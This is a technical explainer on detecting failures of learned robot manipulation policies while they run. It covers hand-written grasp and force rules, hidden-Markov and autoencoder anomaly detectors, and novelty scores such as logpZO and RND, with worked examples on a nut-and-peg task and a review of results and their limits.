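# Detecting failures of learned robot policies while they run, and falling back safely

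## Why learned robot policies need a monitor while they run

A robot policy is the controller that turns observations into motion commands. The observations are typically camera images and the angles of the robot's joints, often with a written instruction. A learned policy is a neural network trained to do this, most often on recordings of people steering the robot through the task. Such a policy can fold a towel without an engineer writing rules for towels, but it can also drop the towel and go through the remaining motions with empty grippers.

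A runtime monitor is a separate component that tracks the policy while it runs. When an attempt seems to be going wrong, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot falls back by stopping, retrying, or handing control to a person.

### From observation to action

Most current policies plan a short stretch of movement at a time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the usual cycle. At time *t*, the policy takes in an observation and predicts actions for the next *h* steps, called an action chunk. The robot executes only the first *k* of these before the policy predicts again from a new observation. If *h* is 16 and *k* is 8, the robot executes steps 1 to 8, and the next prediction covers steps 9 to 24. Steps 9 to 16 then have two predictions, which should roughly agree when the policy is working properly. The cycle repeats until the task succeeds, fails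 or runs out of time, and each such attempt is called a rollout.

Demonstrators may solve the same problem in different ways. If one passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a network that averages the two drives straight into it. A diffusion policy avoids this by sampling. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a plausible action chunk remains. A flow policy learns a direction from noise to actions and is faster because it usually needs fewer steps. Both kinds sample, so the same observation can produce a different chunk each time, and variation alone does not prove that the policy is failing.

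A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger policy that follows written instructions across many tasks. Its developers start from a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes images and text and answers in text, and train it further on robot data. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters. About 860 million of them form an "action expert", a network that takes the VLM's internal activations as input and generates the action chunk by the flow method.

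### How often policies fail on unfamiliar tasks

*SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, cites earlier evaluations in which VLAs published up to 2024 succeeded in as many as 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training and 30–60% at new ones. Newer models still fail often. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on 120 household pick-and-place tasks in a simulator. The policies had trained only on data from real robots, so none could have memorised the simulated scenes. The best, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts. On NVIDIA's leaderboard for the same test, the best VLA succeeds in 49.2%. The top entry of any type, which NVIDIA classes as an agentic language model, succeeds in 86.0% and so still fails about one attempt in seven.

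Learned policies do worse when scenes are cluttered or objects are hidden. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five generalist policies on eight simulated tasks, and no policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. None of the five ever got an object out of a container such as a drawer. A planner with full knowledge of each scene solved them all, so the scenes were feasible. But all five policies had their final round of training on the same dataset, and Guru and colleagues suspect that this shared data, more than network design, explains why they fail in similar ways. The results may therefore apply less to VLAs in general than they seem to.

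Results on real robots are similar, though the evidence is thinner. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, reports a 45% success rate across 30 real-world tasks, even after further training on demonstrations of those tasks.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained and those in which it is deployed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) summarises earlier benchmark studies, which found policies more sensitive to a moved camera or a different starting position of robot and objects than to new lighting or a new background. The sensitivity to camera position is a problem for anyone who installs a robot, because a camera bracket that slips by a few centimetres is easy to overlook.

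### Why small errors grow and the policy stays silent

A policy's actions determine what it sees next. If the gripper closes a centimetre off, the object hangs at an angle that no demonstrator ever produced. The policy then has to predict its next chunk of actions from an unfamiliar image. Those actions will probably be slightly worse, which leads to an even less familiar image. Agia, following earlier work on imitation learning, counts these compounding errors among the main reasons learned policies fail outside their training conditions.

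Longer tasks are more likely to fail even without this feedback. If a policy gets each chunk right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it cannot recover from them, it completes a 50-chunk task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The probability is lower if each error makes the next more likely, and higher if the policy has learned to recover.

The policy's output shows none of this. Training maximises the average of log π(**a** | **o**, *C*), the log-probability of the demonstrated action chunk **a** given the recent observations **o** and the instruction *C*. This objective doesn't include whether the task succeeded. After an object is dropped, the policy produces action chunks exactly as it did before. In simulated rollouts from *SAFE*, two VLAs miss the grasp but still proceed to the placing motion.

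A policy's action probabilities may not reveal that it is failing. Some VLAs write their actions as tokens, the way a language model writes words, and attach a probability to each. In the tests in *SAFE*, scores built from these probabilities were on average little better than chance at telling failed rollouts from successful ones. The internal activations of the same models did separate the two, so the network contains usable information about failure, but the policy has no output that reports it. Even π0.7, which Ai and colleagues trained with human labels for mistakes, receives those labels as part of its prompt. An operator can use them to request mistake-free behaviour, but they do not give the model a way to signal that it has just made a mistake.

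### One nut, one peg, many failures

A standard simulated test asks a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it over a peg. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a flow policy that succeeded in 90% of 1,000 rollouts and a diffusion policy that succeeded in 93% of 125, under conditions like those in training. These are good success rates, but the flow policy still failed about a hundred times.

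The failures have little in common. Xu and colleagues show six from a single policy: the nut slips out of the gripper early or late, lands on the peg tilted up, tilted down or slightly askew, or is never picked up. A slip is sudden, and the fingers close further than the thickness of the nut should allow. When the nut lands tilted, the arm can complete every motion on schedule, and perhaps only a camera can detect that the nut is a few millimetres out of place. After a missed grasp, the arm may still move to the peg and open its empty gripper.

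The arm may also fail in two other ways, which Agia describes for robots in general. It may stall above the peg and issue nearly the same command until time runs out, or it may carry the nut smoothly and without hesitation to a spot beside the peg and leave it there.

Agia divides these failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, successive action chunks contradict one another. For example, one approaches the peg from the left and the next from the right, so the arm jitters between them and may hit something. In a failure to make progress, the chunks are consistent with each other but the task still does not advance. The stall and the confident misplacement are both of this second kind. The distinction matters because contradiction shows up within a chunk or two, whereas lack of progress becomes visible only over a longer stretch, and detecting it requires knowing what the task was.

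Agia adds that failures to make progress need no urgent response. That is true when a robot stalls, but less convincing when it smoothly sets a glass down past the edge of a table. *ActProbe* (2026), a paper on early failure detection, lists commitment to unrecoverable actions among the typical ways policies fail.

The quiet failures are also common. In the cluttered scenes of Guru and colleagues, policies acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time. In a sample of 200 scenes, reaching for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop in success as clutter increased. According to *X2Real* (2026), another simulated benchmark, current policies also frequently complete the early parts of a long task and then fail at the final steps that demand precision. At that stage, a monitor may have only seconds to respond.

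A mistake does not always make the attempt fail, either. Yang and colleagues show a rollout in which the robot puts an orange into the bin without being asked to, then completes the task.

### Signal, score, threshold, alarm, fallback

Nearly all monitors run the same loop, though the signals they read differ greatly. The monitor reads a signal, such as the gripper's opening, a camera image, the latest action chunk or the activations inside the policy. From this signal it computes a failure score, a single number that should be higher when failure looks more likely. It then compares the score with a threshold, which people usually set from the scores of earlier successful rollouts. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback takes over. If *s*ₜ is the score at step *t* and δₜ is the threshold at that step, the alarm comes at the first *t* for which *s*ₜ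 > δₜ. The threshold may change over the rollout because an empty gripper, for example, is normal at the start but a sign of failure halfway to the peg.

For the slipping nut, the signal is the distance between the gripper's fingers, and the score is how far that distance falls short of the nut's thickness while the arm is supposed to be carrying the nut. When the nut slips out, the fingers close, the score rises above the threshold, and the robot stops and goes back to try another grasp. When the robot places the nut beside the peg, the same monitor computes a normal score throughout. The signal, score, threshold and response can each fail separately, and changing the threshold doesn't help if the signal contains no information about the failure.

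Detecting a failure under way means noticing that the nut has slipped. Predicting a failure means raising the alarm while the nut is still in the gripper. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) attempts this by combining unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions, and *ActProbe* also reports alarms before a failure is recognisable in the images. Judging a finished attempt means deciding from the whole recording whether the nut ended up on the peg. This can help to sort training data or decide whether to retry, but it comes too late to prevent damage.

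Published results don't always clearly separate detecting a failure from predicting one. Most tests label a rollout only as a success or a failure, without marking when things went wrong, so an early alarm may be a real prediction or a lucky guess. For *SAFE*, people reviewed the failed rollouts and marked when the failure happened or when someone should have stepped in. Readers need such marks to tell whether an alarm came before the failure.

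### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

The table uses nine invented rollouts of the nut task to define the measures. The monitor's threshold is fixed at 0.60. The last column gives the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

| Rollout | Outcome | What happened | Highest failure score | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Clean placement | 0.20 | none |
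| 2 | Success | Clean placement | 0.30 | none |
| 3 | Success | Slow approach | 0.35 | none |
| 4 | Success | Nut lands askew, then settles | 0.45 | none |
| 5 | Success | First grasp misses, second works | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Failure | Nut slips out of the gripper | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 7 | Failure | Arm stalls above the peg | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 8 | Failure | Nut stays tilted on the peg | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 9 | Failure | Nut set down beside the peg | 0.40 | none |

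The **false-alarm rate** is the share of successful rollouts with at least one alarm, which here is one in five, or 20%. Because a single alarm is enough to count a successful rollout as a false alarm, checking more often tends to raise the rate. If each of 50 checks carried an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, about 39% of successful rollouts would contain one.

The **detection rate** is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, here three in four, or 75%. Rollout 9 is a missed failure. Many papers call the detection rate the true positive rate, and call the share of successful rollouts without an alarm the true negative rate.

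**Balanced accuracy** is the average of those two rates, (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775. Plain accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. With the flow policy of Xu and colleagues, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 90% of rollouts but catch no failures. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as chance.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The four failures and five successes in the table form 20 pairs, and the failure has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Chance is again 0.5. This calculation uses the highest score of each rollout, as *SAFE* does, because that score determines whether the rollout ever crosses a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.38 would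 catch rollout 9 but double the false-alarm rate to 40%, while the AUROC would stay at 0.85. Whether to lower it depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

**Detection time** is how far into a failed rollout the first alarm comes. The average over the three detected failures is 0.65. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as 1, which would raise the average for the same nine rollouts to 0.74. Agia reports the time in seconds. Two papers can therefore report quite different detection times for monitors that behave identically.

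## Hand-written rules and sensor models

Engineers monitored robots long before anyone trained a policy to turn images into motion. The early robots followed explicit plans, so a program could look up the intended result of each step and check whether the robot had achieved it. Later monitors compared force, sound and joint readings with recordings of earlier successes. Some of these checks now run alongside learned policies.

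### Conditions before and after each step

In 1971 the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS planned a sequence of actions, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out and monitored the results. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that PLANEX was necessary because an action in the real world may not have its intended effect, and sensor data may be wrong.

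Each action had a written description. Before the robot can go through a door from room 1 to room 2, it must be in room 1 and the door must connect the two rooms. These are the action's preconditions. Afterwards the robot should be in room 2, which is the expected effect, or postcondition. From these descriptions PLANEX computed, for every point in the plan, the facts that had to be true for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes calls such a set a kernel. If *P*ᵢ is the set of preconditions of action *i*, and *A*ᵢ is the set of facts that the action makes true, then

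*K*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ \ *A*ᵢ)

Before action *i*, its own preconditions must hold, along with anything that later steps need and action *i* does not supply. The last kernel contains the facts that show the task is complete.

Before every action, PLANEX tested the kernels in reverse order, starting with the last. If the last kernel held, the task was done. Otherwise, PLANEX ran the action belonging to the latest kernel that held, so it could skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. If no kernel held, it called STRIPS to make a new plan. Many facts belong to several kernels, so *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) stored the plan in a "triangle table", a staircase-shaped grid in which each action has a column listing the facts it adds and showing how long they remain true. Each kernel is a rectangle in this grid, and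 PLANEX never had to test the same entry twice in one search.

Fikes traces an imagined run in which the robot has to bring three boxes together. The robot's map has the first box in the wrong place, leaves out another box that stands in the way, and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to the map. The same kernel still holds, so PLANEX repeats the action. The robot then finds that the first box is misplaced on the map and corrects its position. That box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips the push. No kernel holds at the closed door, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room.

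PLANEX tested its conditions against the map, though, and the map showed the door as open until the robot reached it. Manipulation has the same problem, because a condition such as "the gripper holds the nut" is easy to write but has to be checked with sensor readings. A learned policy adds another difficulty, because its action chunks aren't labeled with the step they belong to.

### A grasp check and a force limit

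The position of the gripper's fingers can settle the question for the nut. Suppose the part of the nut between the fingers is 20 mm thick, and the controller reads the finger width and the contact force 100 times a second. An engineer might then write the rules below. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| Phase | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approach | Contact force stays below 5 N |
| Grasp | 0.3 s after the command to close, finger width is between 17 and 23 mm |
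| Carry | Finger width stays between 17 and 23 mm |
| Place | Contact force stays below 15 N |
| Every phase | The phase ends within 10 s |

For the width and force rules, the monitor raises an alarm only after three bad readings in a row, so that one noisy reading does not stop the robot.

In one rollout the fingers close to 20.2 mm and the grasp check passes. Two seconds later the nut slips, and the next three width readings are 14, 6 and 1 mm. The third triggers the alarm, 20 ms after the first. In another rollout the nut catches on the rim of the peg while the arm keeps pushing down, and the force climbs through 8, 13, 18, 22 and 25 N. Again the third bad reading triggers the alarm, when the force is already well above the force limit. The grasp rule also detects a missed grasp, and the time limit detects an arm that stalls above the peg.

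But the rules miss a nut that ends up tilted on the peg or beside it if the force stays low and every phase ends on time. A different object of about the same thickness also passes the grasp check. The grasp rule raises a false alarm when the first grasp misses but the policy would have succeeded on its second try. To allow a second try, the engineer has to add another rule.

A new task usually needs new thresholds, and sometimes a different signal. Two layers of towel may be 2 mm thick, so the gap between the gripper's fingers barely distinguishes holding a towel from holding nothing. Force limits also vary by task. *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Anomaly Detection During Robot Manipulation* (Park, Erickson and colleagues, 2016) reports forces recorded as a robot pushed household objects. Its force plots have scales up to 35 N for a microwave door and 40 N for a toaster, but only 8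 N for a light switch. A limit low enough to protect the switch would probably stop the robot whenever it closed the microwave.

An engineer would have to set 960 limits for the 120 household tasks of Yang and colleagues, assuming four phases per task and two limits per phase. A VLA also accepts instructions that nobody listed in advance, so the engineer cannot write every rule beforehand. A language model could instead write the rules when an instruction arrives.

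### Comparing readings with past successes

Recordings can supply the limits instead. *Parts assembly using signature analysis*, a patent from the late 1980s, notes that many earlier robot monitors used fixed maximum and minimum forces. The alternative is to record the whole force curve. A machine produces much the same curve, called its signature, each time it repeats a process, and the curve changes when the process does.

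Rodriguez, Bourne and colleagues (2010), in *Failure Detection in Assembly*, applied this to electronics assembly. They found that a cheap sensor measuring force along a single axis was enough to detect failures, so a sensor measuring three forces and three torques was unnecessary. They also compressed each force curve with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation between curves. This reduces each recording to a few numbers, so the classifier needs fewer examples to learn from. But the approach classifies an assembly only after it is over, which is too late to stop a part from jamming.

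The two-armed robot in *Skill learning and task outcome prediction for manipulation* (Pastor, Kalakrishnan and colleagues, 2011) learned to make a straight pool stroke and to flip a box with chopsticks. As it moved, it compared its sensor readings with those from earlier successes, and it aborted when the readings indicated a failure. As Park and colleagues describe the rule, the monitor used earlier successes to calculate a mean μₜ and a standard deviation σₜ for each signal at each moment. A new reading *x* then has a *z*-score of (*x* − μₜ)/σₜ, which is large when the reading is unusual for that moment. The monitor predicted a failure when at least five signals had *z*-scores that were too large for three time steps in a row.

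Requiring five signals to fail the test, rather than one, reduces false alarms. Suppose there are 20 signals, each with a 5% chance of failing at any time step in a normal run. If they are independent, at least one fails at 64% of time steps, but five or more fail at only about 0.3%. The true rate for five or more would be higher because real signals are not independent, since one bump disturbs several joints at once.

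Associative Skill Memories, a 2012 system, continued this line of work. *Recovery Chaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) describes it as treating a deviation from the sensor readings of earlier successful runs as a failure. If a monitor compares readings by clock time, however, a delay can look like a failure. When the robot reaches the microwave door half a second late, the monitor compares a reading from before contact with earlier runs' readings from after contact, and nearly every signal looks wrong.

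### A hidden Markov model of force and sound

Park and colleagues used an estimate of the task's progress instead of elapsed time. When their robot pushes a microwave door shut, the force rises as the latch makes contact, drops as the latch springs down with a loud click, and rises again because the robot keeps pushing for a fixed time. A hidden Markov model represents this as a series of stages that the monitor cannot observe directly, each with its own typical readings. Their model had 10 or 20 stages for the pushing tasks and could only stay in a stage or move forward. Each stage also includes the correlation between force and sound, so a click without the usual drop in force counts as unusual even if each reading would be normal alone.

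For pushing, the inputs were the size of the contact force and the loudness picked up by a microphone on the tool. For a second task, feeding people yogurt, the inputs also included the distance and angle between spoon and mouth. The score is the log-likelihood *L*ₜ, the logarithm of the probability the trained model assigns to all readings up to time *t*. A low value means the run does not resemble earlier successes.

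Even in good runs, *L*ₜ changes a lot over the course of a task, so a fixed threshold would be too strict in one stage or too loose in another. The monitor therefore estimates the current stage and looks up the mean μ and standard deviation σ of *L* at the same point in earlier successes. It raises an alarm when

*L*ₜ < μ − *c*σ

If μ is 120, σ is 15 and *c* is 2, the alarm triggers below 90. Raising *c* reduces false alarms but increases missed failures.

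Park and colleagues tested pushing on ten objects, with 307 normal runs and 93 in which they caused a fault. They put the tool in the wrong place, fixed the mechanism in place, or blocked it with things such as a towel, a stapler or a finger. In one run, a rubber pad kept the microwave door from closing. The expected click never came, the force was too low, and the score fell below the threshold early in the push. The feeding tests had six able-bodied participants, with 20 normal and 12 abnormal attempts each. For the abnormal attempts, the team added errors to the estimated mouth position, or the participants pushed the robot, shouted "stop" or moved away.

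Combining the sensors worked better than using any one alone, and the varying threshold worked better than a fixed one. Force alone did fairly well for pushing but poorly for feeding, perhaps because the force on a spoon fluctuates while it is in someone's mouth. Park and colleagues give these results only as curves, without a summary number. They also trained and tested each model on the same object or person, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar microwave.

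In *A multimodal execution monitor with anomaly classification for robot-assisted feeding*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested a later version with eight able-bodied people and with a man with severe quadriplegia who used the robot at home. It detected 12 kinds of anomaly with 83% accuracy for the able-bodied participants and 86% for the man at home. Its accuracy at identifying the cause of each anomaly fell from 81% with the able-bodied participants to 54% in the home.

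### Reconstructing seventeen signals

The hidden Markov model relied on a few signals that the researchers had picked by hand. In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-Based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2018) wanted to avoid that choice, so they used 17 signals, sampled 20 times a second: loudness, three components of force, the torques of seven arm joints, and the three-dimensional positions of the spoon and the mouth.

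An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. This one reduced the 17 signals to three numbers. Its training data contained only normal runs, so it should rebuild normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The LSTM part gives the network a memory of earlier readings. The variational part means that it outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for each signal instead of a single value. The failure score is the negative log-likelihood of the actual readings under this output:

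*s*ₜ = ½ Σᵢ [(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² + log σᵢ² + log 2π]

Suppose one signal, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from its rebuilt value by 0.10. If the network gives it a standard deviation of 0.05, the first term adds 2.0 to the score. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the term adds only 0.125. An unexpected force therefore raises the score more at moments when the force is usually steady.

The threshold varies here as well. A separate regression model takes the three compressed numbers, **z**ₜ, and predicts the score a normal run would have at that point. The threshold is this prediction plus a constant, δₜ = *f*(**z**ₜ) + *c*. At the same false-alarm rate, the varying threshold gave a higher detection rate than a fixed one.

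Park and colleagues tested the monitor on 352 feeding runs, 160 of them abnormal, with eight able-bodied people. They trained on seven people and tested on the eighth, repeating this for each person, which is a harder test than the one in 2016. They used another 1,203 normal runs, with other participants, only for pre-training. The monitor's AUROC was 0.871 with all 17 signals and 0.856 with four hand-picked signals. A hidden Markov model reached 0.812 on the same four. It could not use all 17 because its probabilities became too small for the computer to represent.

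Most of the improvement therefore came from the new model. The extra signals added little, though they did save the work of choosing.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to learned policies. The feeding robot used predefined motions, adjusted to the person's position. Park and colleagues noted in 2016 that such stereotyped motions make anomalies easier to detect. A diffusion policy, by contrast, may pass an obstacle on either side, so quite different joint torques can be normal. Another limitation is that this kind of monitor measures how unusual a run is, and an unusual run can still succeed. Some of the 12 anomalies, such as background noise, need not stop the spoon from reaching the mouth.

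### Where rules keep an advantage

A finger-width rule needs one comparison per reading, so it can run as fast as the sensor does. The force sensor in the 2016 tests delivered 1,000 readings a second, and a rule that waits for three bad readings would raise its alarm 2 ms after the first. The autoencoder's checks were 50 ms apart, and in that time an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 mm. (Even a very fast rule is no substitute for a safety-rated stop, which is a certified function of the robot's controller.)

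An operator can also read the reason for the alarm. A message such as "Finger width 1 mm while carrying, expected 17 to 23" shows where to look, which a high reconstruction score does not. The message doesn't explain why the fingers closed, but it narrows down the possible causes.

Rules are also a simple way to use force measurements. Many learned policies receive only images and joint angles, and a jammed nut can look much like one that is about to slide down the peg. A monitor that checks the measured force against a limit uses information that such a policy doesn't have.

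Vats and colleagues combine engineered controllers and hand-designed failure detectors with a learned recovery policy that takes over after an alarm. In one task the robot places a box on a shelf, but its grip is slightly off, so the box hits the shelf and slips in the gripper. The detectors respond to high force, a slip or a dropped object. When one fires, the recovery policy pushes the box against the shelf wall to straighten it, then returns control to the placing controller. Vats and colleagues trained the recovery policy in simulation by reinforcement learning and ran it on a real arm without further training.

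In that training, an attempt that triggered a detector ended with a reward of zero, so the hand-written rules also helped determine what the policy learned to avoid. This makes the force limit harder to choose, because it has to be low enough to catch the collision but high enough to let the robot push against the wall on purpose.

Vats and colleagues assume that the detectors fire while recovery is still possible, but acknowledge that failure detection is not guaranteed for every task. The assumption is reasonable for the shelf task, because the collision produces a force before the box falls.

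## Detecting unfamiliar situations from successful runs alone

The feeding robot's autoencoder learned only from normal runs, and its score measured how far a new run departed from them. Later monitors apply the same idea to learned policies, usually with camera images as the main signal. They compute a type of failure score called a novelty score, which is high when the current situation is unlike anything in earlier successful runs.

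### Why leave failures out

Failures are hard to collect. The policy that placed the square nut failed in at least six ways, and a classifier trained on slipped nuts may not recognise a tilted one. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that had to record about 2,000 trajectories, roughly two hours of data, to train a failure classifier. Successful runs are easier to collect because the demonstrations already exist, and anyone who tests a policy before deployment will record more.

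*SAFE* describes these methods as treating any deviation from successful runs as a failure. This is a strong assumption, because it requires failures to look unfamiliar and unfamiliar situations to end in failure. A slipped nut does look unfamiliar, because the gripper is empty at a point where it held the nut in every successful run. But a robot can successfully fold a towel of a colour it has never seen, and these methods could wrongly flag that as a failure.

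### Four novelty scores

Most of these monitors use a vision network to reduce the images to a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and compare those instead of raw pixels. They may also add the robot's joint readings to the list. For the nut task, Xu and colleagues use an observation **o** of 274 numbers.

**Distance to cluster centres.** This score, called PCA-kmeans, compresses the training observations with principal component analysis and sorts the results into 64 clusters. If *P* is the compression and **c**ₖ is the centre of cluster *k*, the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

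*s*(**o**) = minₖ ‖*P*(**o**) − **c**ₖ‖

The clusters can cover quite different stages of a task, such as reaching for the nut and lowering it onto the peg. But a millimetre of finger width counts as much in the score as a millimetre of arm height, unless someone rescales them first.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used a distance that takes normal variation into account. From the embeddings **z** of successful runs they computed a mean **μ** and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

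*s*(**z**) = √[(**z** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**)]

Suppose finger width averages 20 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, arm height averages 300 mm with a standard deviation of 50 mm, and the two are uncorrelated. A width of 14 mm at normal height scores 6, while a height of 350 mm at normal width scores only 1, even though it is 50 mm from the mean rather than 6 mm. This method is limited because one mean and one covariance describe a single cluster of points, and a task passes through several clusters.

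**Random network distillation (RND).** This method uses two neural networks. The first, *f*_T, has random weights that never change, so its outputs mean nothing. The second, *f*, trains to reproduce those outputs on data from successful runs. In the version Xu and colleagues tested, both networks take the observation and the policy's action chunk **a**:

*s*(**a**, **o**) = ‖*f*_T(**a**, **o**) − *f*(**a**, **o**)‖²

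The second network was trained on familiar inputs, so its output for them nearly matches the fixed network's. If the fixed network outputs (0.8, −0.3) and the trained one outputs (0.7, −0.3), the score is 0.01. On an unfamiliar input, the outputs might be (−0.5, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.4), and the score is 0.61. Because the action chunk is part of the input, the score can also rise when the policy plans an unusual movement in an ordinary scene.

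**logpZO.** Xu and colleagues devised this score themselves. It uses a flow model, like a flow policy, but the flow runs from observations to noise. In training, each observation **o** gets a partner **z** made of random Gaussian noise. The network *f* sees a point on the straight line between them, **o** + *u*(**z** − **o**) with *u* between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction **z** − **o**. At runtime the monitor takes a single step from the new observation and measures where it lands:

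**ẑ** = **o** + *f*(**o**, 0),  *s*(**o**) = ‖**ẑ**‖²

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should land where Gaussian noise is likely, whereas an unfamiliar one may land far from the origin, where noise is improbable. Using a single step changes this somewhat. If the noise partners are independent of the observations, the best prediction at *u* = 0 is −**o**, because the noise averages to zero. A perfectly trained network would then put every familiar observation at the origin, and the score would measure the network's error on unfamiliar ones. This makes logpZO more similar to RND than its name suggests.

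An older score, lopO, uses the same flow model to estimate the probability density of the observation itself. This requires an integral that is hard to estimate when the observation has hundreds of dimensions, and logpZO avoids that integral.

### FAIL-Detect: nine scores on six tasks

Xu and colleagues built a monitor called FAIL-Detect around these scores. They chose a threshold that varies over the rollout to target a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. They compared nine scores, including two baselines, STAC and PCA-kmeans, taken from earlier monitors.

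| Score | Reads | High when |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | observation | the flow model carries the observation far from the origin |
| lopO | observation | the flow model gives the observation a low density |
| CFM | observation | the path from observation to noise is curved |
| NatPN | observation | a classifier has little evidence for assigning it to any cluster |
| DER | observation and actions | a model of the actions reports high uncertainty |
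| RND | observation and actions | the trained network fails to match the random one |
| PCA-kmeans | observation | the nearest cluster centre is far away |
| SPARC | actions | the planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | actions | successive action chunks disagree |

The four simulated tasks were placing the nut, putting a can in a bin, assembling a frame with a hanging tool, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. In half of the tests, the team raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the rollout, as if someone had bumped it. The flow policy's success rate fell from 77% to 53% on the tool task and from 98% to 84% on the can task. Each simulated test of this policy used 1,000 rollouts under normal conditions or 2,000 with the camera moved. Tests of the slower diffusion policy used 125 or 250.

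Xu and colleagues tested two tasks on a real two-armed robot: folding a red towel twice and pushing it to the corner of the table, and standing up a fallen cup, wiping up the spill and putting the towel back. They disturbed the folding task by pulling the towel away after the first fold, and also tried it with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it. For the spill, they used a green towel, though the training data had only white and grey ones. Each test had 20 or 50 rollouts. They set the thresholds from 30 or fewer successful rollouts, compared with about 900 for the flow policy on the simulated nut task.

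The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. If the false alarm rate were exactly the 5% target, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean the monitor caught 57% of failures. RND and logpZO did best overall. In the 16 simulated comparisons (eight settings, two accuracy measures), logpZO came first in 9 or 10 (passages of the paper differ) and RND in 2. PCA-kmeans never came first. On the robot, logpZO came first in 7 of 12 comparisons and RND in none, though RND was among the top three in 8.

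Each logpZO check took about 0.04 seconds on the nut task, so speed was not a problem. Its alarms also made physical sense in the examples that Xu and colleagues show, where the score jumped when the nut left the gripper, when the robot dropped the hammer between its two arms, and when a second fold failed.

However, the two averages overstate how well a monitor would do in practice, because they use the best score in each setting, chosen after the results were in, and someone installing a monitor has to choose beforehand. The robot tests are also small, which makes the problem worse. With 20 failures and 30 successes, a true balanced accuracy of 65% has a sampling error of about 7 points. If eight scores were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would average about 75% by luck. The real errors are not independent, since every score is computed on the same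 rollouts, so the inflation is probably smaller. In one set of 20 rollouts with the green towel, the policy failed only twice, so a single missed failure lowers balanced accuracy by 25 points.

Xu and colleagues also report that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images. In those cases, a novelty score may detect much the same thing as a simple rule based on finger width, even though it takes more computation.

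### The box that was the wrong size

The simulated Close Box task of Agia and colleagues tests whether an unfamiliar situation means the policy will fail. Two mobile robots must fold down the three lids of a box within 24 seconds. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with boxes like those in training, and still succeeded in 41% when the box's scale was outside the training range.

They built three monitors from the Mahalanobis distance, each using embeddings from a different network: the policy's own vision encoder, CLIP, or ResNet, the last two pretrained on general images. Each monitor added up its scores over the rollout and raised an alarm when the sum was unusually large compared with the sums from 50 successful rollouts.

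| Embedding | False alarms, normal boxes | Detection, normal boxes | False alarms, rescaled boxes | Detection, rescaled boxes | Mean detection time, rescaled boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy encoder | 2% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.5 s |

With the rescaled boxes, all three monitors flagged every successful rollout. Their balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as an alarm that is always on. Agia and colleagues explain that these monitors measure only how atypical the state is, not how the policy behaves in it. Adding up the scores probably made matters worse, because a box of the wrong size is visible in every frame and even a slight excess accumulates until it crosses the threshold. The policy encoder's alarm came after 1.6 seconds on average, early enough that the box most likely triggered it, rather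 than anything the robots had done.

Pooling the two conditions hides much of this, because the three monitors were right in a respectable-looking 78% or 79% of all rollouts. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) argues for the opposite practice. It tests monitors for a widely used VLA on kinds of visual change that were absent when they were fitted, to see whether they respond to coming failure or just detect the change.

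Detecting novelty worked much better in another simulated task, where the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and the team changed the block's dimensions. Agia and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure there. A monitor that compared successive action chunks did well in both tasks, so it was possible to detect failures with the rescaled boxes.

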